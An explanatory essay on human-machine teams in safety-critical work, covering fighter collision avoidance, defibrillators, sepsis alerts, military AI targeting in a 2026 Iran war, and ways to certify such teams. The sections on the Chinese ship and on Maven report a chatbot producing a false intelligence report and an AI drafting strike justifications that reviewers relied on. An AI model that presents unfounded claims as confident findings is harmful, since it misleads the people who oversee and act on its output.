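The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a US fighter that is about to hit the ground. It is meant for pilots who fly an undamaged aircraft into terrain because they have passed out, become disoriented or fixated on a target. The system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). According to Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its fighters, the system first prompts the pilot to evade. If the pilot does not act, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity and then returns control.

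Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists three requirements for the system, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. It must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. It must let the pilot fly low, attack targets on the ground and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that a collision-avoidance system ranks preventing collisions last because pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, and it then protects nobody. An unwanted pull-up can also distract or disorient them. The expected-loss comparison leaves out these effects. If a needless pull-up counts as a loss of 1 unit and a crash as a loss of 100, the comparison favors acting even when the machine is right only one time in a hundred. A system built that way would interrupt pilots constantly and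 probably spend most flights switched off.

The system has to act late to avoid interfering with the pilot. A pilot on a low attack run may intend to pull up in two seconds, and until then the flight path looks the same as if the pilot had passed out. In the system's first save, late in 2014, the pilot was diving steeply to fire at a ground target, and the system acted "at the very last possible second", according to an account in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Waiting that long also avoids most conflicts between pilot and machine, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

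Pilots can override the manoeuvre through the controls, but only very briefly. An unconscious pilot cannot do this, but is still protected because the system does not wait for approval. On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student passed out in a hard turn and his aircraft dived. The system pulled it up, saving his life, while his instructor, in another F-16, was still shouting at him to recover.

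The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, published by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because it is more recent. These counts are fairly strong evidence of benefit because the flight path shows where each aircraft was heading and how soon it would have hit the ground. A few of the pilots might still have recovered without help in the last fraction of a second.

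The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, which it says account for 75% of F-16 fatalities. A count of saves cannot confirm the 98% figure, because it omits crashes in which the system was off, failed or acted too late. A better check would compare these crashes per flight hour before and after the system entered service.

### Defibrillators that refuse to shock

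An automated external defibrillator reads the heart's electrical activity through pads on the chest and determines whether a shock could help. A shock can stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, but it does not help a heart with no electrical activity and could be dangerous to one that is beating normally. With a semi-automatic device, a bystander presses the button to deliver the shock, but the button works only if the device has detected a rhythm that a shock can treat. The bystander can therefore withhold a shock but cannot override the device to give one. A fully automatic device gives a warning and then delivers the shock itself.

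An automated external defibrillator has authority over whether a shock is needed, the one judgement that an untrained bystander cannot make. The bystander helps by choosing whom to connect. Instructions tell people to use the device on someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally, so it rarely has to assess a healthy heart.

An automated defibrillator's errors are easy to measure. Cardiologists can label recorded heart rhythms in advance, and engineers can run every new version of the software on the same recordings. In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended that devices detect more than 90% of cases of clear ventricular fibrillation and withhold a shock in more than 99% of cases of normal rhythm. Calling a cardiologist for a second opinion would take too long, since the chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% for each minute without resuscitation or a shock.

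Unlike Auto GCAS, defibrillators have gone through a large randomised trial. The Public Access Defibrillation trial (2004) assigned 993 community sites, such as shopping centres and apartment blocks, to have volunteers trained in resuscitation alone or in resuscitation and defibrillator use. At sites with defibrillators, 30 of 128 people with a cardiac arrest survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 of 107 at the other sites. The volunteers gave no inappropriate shocks. But the FDA received about 72,000 reports of defibrillator failures between 2005 and 2014, and in 2015 it decided to require its strictest form of approval, including a review of how manufacturers build the devices.

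Auto GCAS and defibrillators became acceptable largely because each makes one narrow decision that nobody has time to check, and experts can usually agree afterwards whether it was right. Lack of time would not have been enough on its own. An air-defence crew has about as little time as a fighter pilot in a dive, but a needless missile launch can kill a friendly aircrew, which is far worse than spoiling an attack run with a needless pull-up.

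### Sepsis alerts

Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, makes one of the most widely used sepsis alerts in the United States. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model caught 33% of these cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, but only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it.

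With so many false alarms, requiring a doctor's approval is clearly worthwhile. If q = 0.12 in the expected-loss comparison, either kind of mistake does 100 units of harm, and the doctor catches 60% of wrong alerts but rejects 10% of right ones, then review prevents 52.8 units of harm and causes 1.2, plus the harm from the delay. But approval could not help in the 67% of sepsis cases that the model missed, because there was no alert to review. A doctor who has come to rely on alerts might find their absence reassuring. Wong's team tested only the predictions, not how doctors responded or whether patients did better.

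Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) followed the outcomes of patients monitored by TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for patients' condition (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

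In a companion study led by Katharine Henry, TREWS identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours earlier. The 82% is not directly comparable with the 33% for Epic's model, because the two studies differed in patients, definitions of sepsis and alert thresholds.

The difference in deaths does not prove that TREWS saved lives. Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the study could only compare fast responses with slow or absent ones. Even if the alert were useless, doctors would quickly confirm sepsis in patients with typical symptoms and take longer over confusing cases, which may be harder to treat. Short-staffed wards would also tend to confirm alerts late and delay other care. The researchers adjusted for recorded severity, but medical records contain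 little about how confusing a case seemed or how busy the ward was. The bias could also understate any benefit if doctors responded fastest to the patients most likely to die. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the result, because Johns Hopkins had licensed the technology to Bayesian Health, a company founded by the senior researcher, Suchi Saria.

Randomised trials deal with this problem better. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists saw alerts from Epic's model. With alerts, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The model that had performed poorly in Michigan therefore seems to have helped where a pharmacist was ready to respond. The trial covered only one emergency department,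 so the result may not apply to a ward at night.

The largest recent trial, by Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2025), tested electronic screening on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, with 60,055 patients. The alert used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning. Wards switched it on in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). A hospital that wants to buy a more complex model could reasonably ask whether it does better than this score.

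Epic began overhauling its sepsis model in 2022, recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients and making it less dependent on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A 2024 study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues showed why the second change mattered. When they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised a possible infection, the original model did about as well as chance. Training on local patients should improve accuracy, but it also means that hospitals using "the Epic model" in 2026 may have different models, so a good result at one is weaker evidence that the model works at another.

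Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, announced in 2025 that it would expand its use of Bayesian Health's sepsis alert system after trying it at one hospital. It reported a tenth as many false alerts and 46% more identified sepsis cases. These results are encouraging for the accuracy of the alerts, but they do not establish that fewer patients died, because finding more cases can also mean finding milder ones.

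### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is software that the US military uses to choose targets and coordinate strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone video. Google withdrew from that project in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir took over the work (Defense One, 2026). The software now combines more than 150 kinds of data, according to a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

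The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the software helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before Maven. The total was 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

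Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said that people kept final authority over what to strike and when. Humans therefore approve what the system proposes, an arrangement that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review, if it covers such software at all. It is harder to establish how independent that approval was. Air Force Times reports that Anthropic's Claude model, built into Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who reads that justification starts from an account of the site written by the same system that ranked the target, rather than an independent one.

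### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a chatbot's error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the military that spring. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

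Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

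The account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not determine what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, so the incident is not evidence about Maven in particular.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer might have prompted someone to ask for a source, but commanders were used to trusting reports in the standard format. They could have reviewed every detail of the boarding plan without questioning the claim about the cargo. A late check caught the error, but the accounts do not explain what prompted it, so it might have been luck. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines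 for catching them.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children, though published counts differ slightly. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, says NPR had confirmed a preliminary Pentagon finding of US responsibility. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not released its full report by 26 November. Most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from anonymous officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg.

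According to these officials, the error began in the main targeting database, which still listed the school's site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The land had belonged to a military compound, but satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noted changes in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

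The officials said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since the software may have worked as the contract required while its users assumed it did more. Those users would then have had little reason to look for errors they thought it was checking for.

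Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Target vetting, a separate step that checks the intelligence behind a target, is optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it remains unclear whether Centcom used it here.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Several other facts are not public:

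- what Maven displayed about the site and how highly it ranked it
- whether Claude processed the site or drafted a justification for striking it
- who approved the strike and how long they examined the evidence
- whether anyone questioned the target.

It is also uncertain whether a slower process without AI would have caught the error. The same database entry would have misled planners using paper maps, and a reviewer who checked Maven's recommendation against that entry would have found no discrepancy. But more time would have given someone a better chance to look at a recent photograph. A person familiar with the work said that Palantir added a function after the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind targets, and that it has already caught some anomalies. If that is true, such a check was probably feasible before the war.

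A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. This finding concerns what the state failed to do, so it does not depend on whether a person or a machine first proposed the school as a target.

### The arguments over speed

Cooper said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a missile launcher destroyed early cannot fire at a ship or a base. Maven reportedly cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Planners could in principle spend the time saved on checking. Commanders also describe defensive benefits. In *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*,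 Seck (2026) attributes the claim in the title to Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations.

Critics doubt that militaries use the time in this way. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to review target packages and that mistakes will follow. He also thinks leaders have confused the number of strikes with progress towards winning. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still under way in late November. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that a source told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

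Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results of a decision afterwards, and is less concerned with whether a person or a machine made it. He told Newsweek that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing military tasks. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not provide them.

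The case for speed is strongest for targets that move or are about to fire. It is much weaker for Minab, because a building that has stood in the same place for years will still be there tomorrow. Surprise was a reason to strike many sites at once, but planners could have held back one doubtful site without delaying the other thousand. In the expected-loss comparison, the loss from delaying that one strike was therefore small, even though the operation as a whole was urgent. When planners treat every target as urgent because the operation is urgent, they skip review even for the targets where delay would do the least harm.

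### What operational records can show

When a machine saves a fighter aircraft, the evidence is unusually good. For most other systems, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the machine. Defibrillators and sepsis alerts can be tested in randomised trials, but no commander would choose targets with Maven on some days and without it on others just for comparison. The tenfold increase that CSIS reports is in output. To compare accuracy, researchers would need the share of wrong targets before and after Maven, for similar kinds of target.

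Known mistakes are a poor guide to that share, just as accident reports are a poor guide to how often operators catch errors. If an outdated entry sends a missile into an empty warehouse, perhaps nobody will ever report the error. The Pentagon also cut several of its civilian-harm teams by about 90%, leaving fewer people to find such cases. A fall in recorded errors could therefore mean either that targeting had improved or that fewer people were looking for errors.

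Records of rejected recommendations would help show whether human approval has any effect. Henry's team reported that clinicians did not confirm 62% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. The Pentagon has published no comparable figure for Maven. If it reported that officers removed one target in five, the public would know that they were exercising judgement, but not whether they removed the right ones. A separate team could check that by examining a sample of targets without knowing which ones the officers had accepted.

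The military has legitimate reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who knew how Maven ranks targets could learn to deceive it. But secrecy leaves outsiders to choose between officials' assurances, a supplier's denial and anonymous leaks. Members of Congress are trying to change this for Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a provision in the House defence bill that would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. Officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon still describes it as ongoing, so the 30 days might not start for some time.

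## Who could certify the team

A certifier could find the software sound and the operator competent and still not know whether the two are safe together. Brookings makes the general point that testing teammates individually does not show how the team will perform, because teammates behave differently when they interact. Hughes and Habli list the oversight of a team that "goes beyond individually regulated components" among regulators' unsolved problems.

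An invented example shows how a team can get worse when its machine becomes more accurate. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Eighty of the errors are obvious, and operators catch 90% of those. The other 20 are subtle, and operators catch 10%, so 26 errors get through in total. An update then cuts the number of wrong recommendations to 60, but 50 of them are subtle. Operators catch the same share of each kind as before, and 46 errors get through. Separate tests would show that the software's accuracy had risen from 90% to 94% and that the operators' skill had not changed. Only a test of the new version and the operators together would show the increase in uncaught errors.

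There are also far too many teams to test. If a hospital has 40 emergency staff and any three of them may work a shift with the machine, there are 9,880 trios. If the machine is updated monthly, that makes nearly 120,000 combinations of trio and version a year. A certificate therefore has to cover a range of people and versions, and somebody has to notice when a team moves outside that range.

Police dogs offer a precedent, which fits Wood's comparison with dog handlers. American police dog associations typically certify a dog and its handler as a pair, so a handler who gets a new dog has to qualify again. This is practical because there are few pairs and a dog does not change suddenly.

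Some proposals for certifying human-machine teams concern which body should have the power to refuse a certificate, and others concern what evidence that body should demand, so several could work together.

### Extending the existing regulators

The least disruptive course is for each sector's regulator to extend its own methods. Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, expect this to happen whether or not it is the best course. They argue from path dependence, the tendency to keep an existing arrangement because switching is difficult or expensive, as typists have kept the QWERTY keyboard. On this view, governments will regulate self-driving cars as cars and diagnostic software as a medical device. There is a good practical case for this, since an aviation authority already knows how aircraft fail and can ground a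 fleet, while a new AI authority would have to learn about aircraft, hospitals and weapons together.

Existing regulators can also deal with some kinds of change. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device, so the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA could require such a plan to include a trial with clinicians whenever an update changes the information they get from the software.

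However, this path also preserves the boundaries between products, people and operations. Each authority would extend its methods within its own remit, and still none would cover the team as a whole. Borson and Xu are mostly making a prediction, and they accept that path dependence can persist even when a change would produce a better result.

They also describe insurance as a way of imposing standards. An insurer that covers both a hospital and its doctors has a reason to care how well doctors and software work together. It could require doctors and software to be tested together as a condition of cover, much as fire insurers require sprinklers. But insurers respond to claims, and many patients will never learn that a machine contributed to a bad decision.

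### Regulating the whole system and naming the human's role

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that regulators should regulate the human-machine system as a whole. Policymakers who worry about an algorithm often add a person, a response the paper calls the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They hope to combine human flexibility with machine speed, but the result can be a slow person who rubber-stamps a rigid machine's decisions.

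Their first remedy is for the rules to state the person's role. The person may be there to correct errors, give reasons to the people affected, protect their dignity, slow the process down, take the blame, or simply keep a job, which they call a "warm body" role. The powers a person needs depend on the role. A doctor who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while one who only has to explain it needs to understand the machine's reasons. Stating the role also gives the certifier something to measure, such as the share of wrong recommendations that doctors correct.

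American railway rules come fairly close to this approach. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must keep the operator involved, give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and provide timely feedback on what the system is doing and why. Companies must also document their assumptions about human performance in a form that can later be compared with experience in service. Such a record might have exposed the assumption about pilots' responses in the 737 MAX safety case sooner. In the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, instruments had shown an open valve as closed. Nuclear regulators made human factors part of licensing after the accident, and their guidelines for control rooms now run to 563 pages.

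Crootof and colleagues concede that such detailed regulation is expensive and not always worthwhile, and that agencies which work closely with an industry may come to serve its interests. Their examples also involve equipment that changes slowly. A reactor control room will be much the same a month after it passes a review, unlike software that its developer updates every month.

It is also difficult to find an authority with enough power. To regulate an American emergency department as a whole, one body would need a say over software, doctors' licences and night rosters, which federal, state and private bodies now control respectively. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for splitting duties between providers and users, so that nobody was really responsible for the whole. The final Act keeps the split but gives hospitals their own oversight duty.

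### Staged approval

In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, London and Danks take drug trials as their model. A self-driving car needs approval as both a vehicle and a driver, which no existing system can give. Standards for brakes assume known conditions of use, but a self-driving car has to recognise the conditions for itself. A new drug poses a similar problem because nobody knows in advance everything that affects whether it will work.

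They propose that a regulator approve an "ensemble" made up of the hardware, the software and the assumptions about where and how the vehicle will operate. A delivery truck that runs between fixed depots and an identical truck that drives to any address in a city would belong to different ensembles. Testing would begin in simulators and on controlled tracks to find out where the vehicle fails. It would then move to monitored public roads, starting in easy conditions, and later to wider use under trained engineers who log every intervention. Monitoring would continue after approval. The regulator could learn little from a claim of two million accident-free miles without knowing the conditions on those miles.

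The regulator could withhold approval, compel developers to disclose data from every stage, and order modifications. It would also re-evaluate the whole team whenever any part of it changed.

London and Danks wrote about vehicles, but an ensemble could easily include operators. Approval of an emergency adviser for senior doctors on a day shift would then not automatically cover a junior doctor working alone at night. Unlike in ordinary product approval, the regulator would approve the people and their working conditions along with the machine.

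London and Danks acknowledge that their system would slow development, that industry might capture the regulator, and that developers would resist because they would bear most of the cost. The system would also test vehicles on road users who had not consented. They reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that it is better to have a regulator who can stop the experiment. Their reply is reasonable as long as the regulator learns of trouble quickly.

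Frequent updates are a harder problem, because software can change during its trial, whereas a drug stays the same. In the invented example, harmful errors rose from 26 to 46 per 1,000 recommendations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,360 recommendations under each version. A department that receives 40 recommendations a day would take 34 days to collect that many for one version. If the developer updates the software monthly, it would replace the version under test before the researchers had enough data.

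### Proof of performance in place of a human decision

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would stop requiring human control over autonomous weapons and instead require proof that they perform better than people. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that people under time pressure seldom have meaningful control. In 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq after mistaking them for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this.

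Cummings argues that a person should certify in advance that a target is legitimate and under what conditions forces may attack it. Manufacturers and the military should then have to prove that the weapon can identify and engage that target better than a human could in similar circumstances. If it can, she thinks armed forces have an obligation to use it. She would also end the indemnity that protects American weapons makers from liability for accidents on the battlefield.

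Her proposal removes one of the hardest interactions to certify. If no operator reviews the machine's choices during an attack, nobody has to estimate how many of its errors an operator would catch. The experiments on human-AI decisions give her proposal some support, since people tended to make the results worse when the AI was the better decision-maker.

Cummings concedes that nobody has worked out how to certify that an autonomous system outperforms people at a complex, safety-critical task. Her examples of failure, such as image recognition that failed on a bus lying on its side, are old, but rare errors are still hard to measure. A tester needs about 30,000 decisions without a harmful error to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur less than once in 10,000 decisions. The result also depends on which human the tester compares the machine with. A machine might outperform a pilot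 at the end of a long mission but not a rested pilot with better information.

Certifying the weapon would also not check the choice of target. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Planners meant to hit a warehouse about 500 yards away, but they had used faulty maps, and reviewers missed the error. A more accurate weapon would still have hit the embassy. The mistake came from a team of planners, data and reviewers, as it seems to have done in Minab.

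### Licences for machines and layers of evidence

Eric Bressman and colleagues suggested in 2025 that clinical AI might need something like a doctor's licence. Device regulators check whether a product performs a stated function, but a general medical model may answer questions about almost any disease. Doctors' work is equally broad, and they are regulated through examinations, supervised practice and discipline. The proposed Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs in the United States if the relevant state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it.

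In *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) also start from the way people qualify, but they explain why the same tests can't simply be used for software. A written examination works for people because they cannot memorise everything and so have to reason, whereas software might memorise the answers without being able to apply them. Examiners also assume a great deal about people, such as that a pilot would notice if a wing had come off and would prefer not to crash. A certifier of autonomous systems would have to write down such assumptions and test them.

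A medical board might also be reluctant to suspend the licence of a widely used model, because every hospital in the state would lose the model on the same day, whereas suspending a doctor removes only one doctor. And a licence covers only one member of the team, so a doctor and a machine could pass their separate examinations and still work badly together.

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles immediate control, as an autopilot does when it holds a course. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as those for airspace. The principles layer handles situations where no rule fits or a rule should be overridden. For example, a failing drone might have to cross a forbidden boundary over empty land to avoid crashing in a town. A certifier could test the reactions in simulation, use mathematical methods to prove that the software follows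 the rules, and examine the principles through difficult scenarios.

The framework would also require regulators to state more precisely what the system must do, what it must never do and how much work it must handle. Without a required workload, an air traffic system could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft, and a sepsis alert could catch every case by flagging every patient.

Engineers can sometimes show that a whole system is safe by proving that each part meets its specification and that the defined relationships between the parts guarantee the overall result. But Fisher and colleagues note that the human's expected behaviour usually has no precise specification, because everyone assumes that a trained operator will act professionally. Their framework focuses on full autonomy and leaves legal responsibility aside. It is also hard to apply to a large language model, which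 has no separate set of rules for engineers to inspect.

### Outside assessors and self-certification

Governments that lack technical staff can let private bodies judge compliance with public rules, as the EU does with notified bodies for medical devices. An assessor that specialised in human-machine teams could run simulators and compare results across many hospitals. But the manufacturer usually chooses the assessor and pays its fees. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Regulators could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning assessors and paying them from a levy on the industry, although they would still have to check that the assessors examined more than the paperwork.

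The operating organisation knows the most about the team. A hospital can see which staff are new, how busy the night shift is and what happens when the software disagrees with a senior doctor. It can also test the team where the team works, within days of an update. No outside body could easily match this, so a workable scheme would probably involve some local testing.

Self-certification is weak because the hospital would be judging its own arrangements, as Uber did with its test cars before the fatal crash in Tempe. Crootof and colleagues have a similar worry about self-assessment under the draft AI Act, which they contrast with licensing by an authority that can refuse. A small hospital might also lack the staff and equipment for a proper test, even if its managers were honest.

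### Who answers for harm

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns and changes after it leaves its maker, neither the maker nor the user may have enough control over it to deserve blame for what it does. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, argue that teams complicate this because communication goes both ways. In one of their scenarios, a pilot attacks a convoy that sensor drones have assessed as a military target, and the vehicles turn out to be carrying refugees. The drones misread the data, but the pilot relied on them. Walker-Munro and Assaad think liability should depend on how the human and the machine interacted in each case. It would matter, for instance, whether the pilot could have seen the raw images and had time to look at them.

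Tony Gillespie (2022) examined teams that move tasks between a human leader and a machine as they work. Legal authorities presume that a human is ultimately responsible for an automated system, but it is often unclear which human, or even which laws apply. He proposes an architecture that limits what each part of the system may do and refers any action requiring human judgement to the user. Investigators could then at least see from the design who was supposed to decide. However, a referral that leaves the operator only ten seconds to act could transfer legal responsibility to them without giving them a real chance to exercise judgement.

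In that case there would be no gap, but the law would hold the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. Helmsmen then transferred steering between stations without realising it, partly because the on-screen notice was so small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and he later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The people who developed and deployed the system faced no known consequences.

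Liability can also discourage operators from disagreeing with a machine. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids and other controlled drugs. The company behind it insists that its risk score does not replace a doctor's judgement, but doctors who overrule a high score could be prosecuted for overprescribing. A certifier who assumed that doctors would reject bad scores would probably be too optimistic.

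One way to reduce these problems is to let injured patients claim compensation without proving which member of the team made the mistake. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, does this in part. It treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for a defect introduced by its own update. But the patient still has to show that there was a defect, which may be hard if the software worked as designed but misled a tired doctor.

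Better records would also help, such as a log of which version was running, what was on the display, who had authority and how many seconds the operator had. Without such a log, a court may have little evidence beyond the fact that the operator pressed "approve".

### What surveys show

EASA's ethics survey asked roughly 230 aviation professionals to rate eight hypothetical uses of AI on comfort, trust and acceptance. Two-thirds of them rejected at least one use. If respondents had only a 13% chance of rejecting each use, independently of the others, about two-thirds would still reject at least one. Respondents also chose to take part, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

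For *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues surveyed staff at their own company, Sonalysts, about the design of a simulator for research on human-AI teams. The staff had military backgrounds and experience of command and control, and 12 of the 13 invited completed the survey. They wanted the simulator to include large amounts of incoming data, complex decisions and "teams of teams" that could communicate in speech, in text and face to face.

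Almost everyone responded to the survey, but they all worked for the company that ran it. Five of the twelve said they did not know how teams were structured in the new command concept that the simulator was to be modelled on. The survey is therefore weak evidence about military opinion in general. Its advice on realism is still useful to a certifier, because a test with one operator and one screen would leave out everything people say to each other.

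In a November 2024 American Medical Association survey of 1,183 physicians, 47% ranked increased oversight first among regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI tools. The association represents doctors, and Crootof and colleagues point out that its preferred term, "augmented intelligence", suits a profession that wants to keep its jobs.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. In a 2023 survey of 2,039 American adults by Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt, 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them. Both surveys used panels recruited by random sampling, so self-selection is less of a concern, but attitudes may have changed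 since then.

Nong and Platt's findings are a problem for self-certification, because a hospital's own assurance would probably not satisfy many of its patients. The findings do not show that hospitals would test their teams badly, or which other body patients would trust more.

### A model that changes every month

Suppose an American emergency team uses an app built on a general-purpose language model. The team describes a patient's condition aloud, and the app recommends what to do next. The model's developer updates it on the first of each month. This month's version scores higher on medical exam questions, but it sounds more confident and offers fewer alternatives.

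The developer sees the change first but knows nothing about the team. The app's maker learns of it only if the developer announces it or the maker runs its own tests. Doctors may notice that the answers read differently. The FDA's powers depend on a product's intended use, so they would cover an app sold for urgent medical advice but might not cover the developer of a model sold for general use.

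| Proposal | Who would see the change | Who could test the team | Who could stop its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators | The FDA, if the app company reports it | The app company, in trials with clinicians | The FDA |
| Staged approval | The new regulator, through compulsory disclosure | Developer and selected hospitals | The new regulator |
| Certified performance | The certifier, if each version needs new proof | Nobody, because the test covers the machine alone | The certifier |
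| Whole-system regulation | The chosen authority, if developers must report to it | That authority or the hospital, against the stated human role | That authority, if the law gives it enough power |
| Licence as a practitioner | The state board, if the licence is for one version | Supervising doctors, during probation | The board, within its state |
| Independent assessor | The assessor, if its contract requires notice | The assessor, in a simulator | The regulator that relies on its certificate |
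| Self-certification | The hospital, if the developer gives notice | The hospital | The hospital, for itself |
| Layered framework | Engineers with access to the model | Nobody, without a specification of the staff | The regulator that adopts the framework |

Every proposal in the table depends on someone being told about the update. A hospital could require notice in its contract and keep the old version until it had tested the new one. It could then give its teams simulated cases, some with deliberately wrong advice, and compare how many errors they caught with each version.

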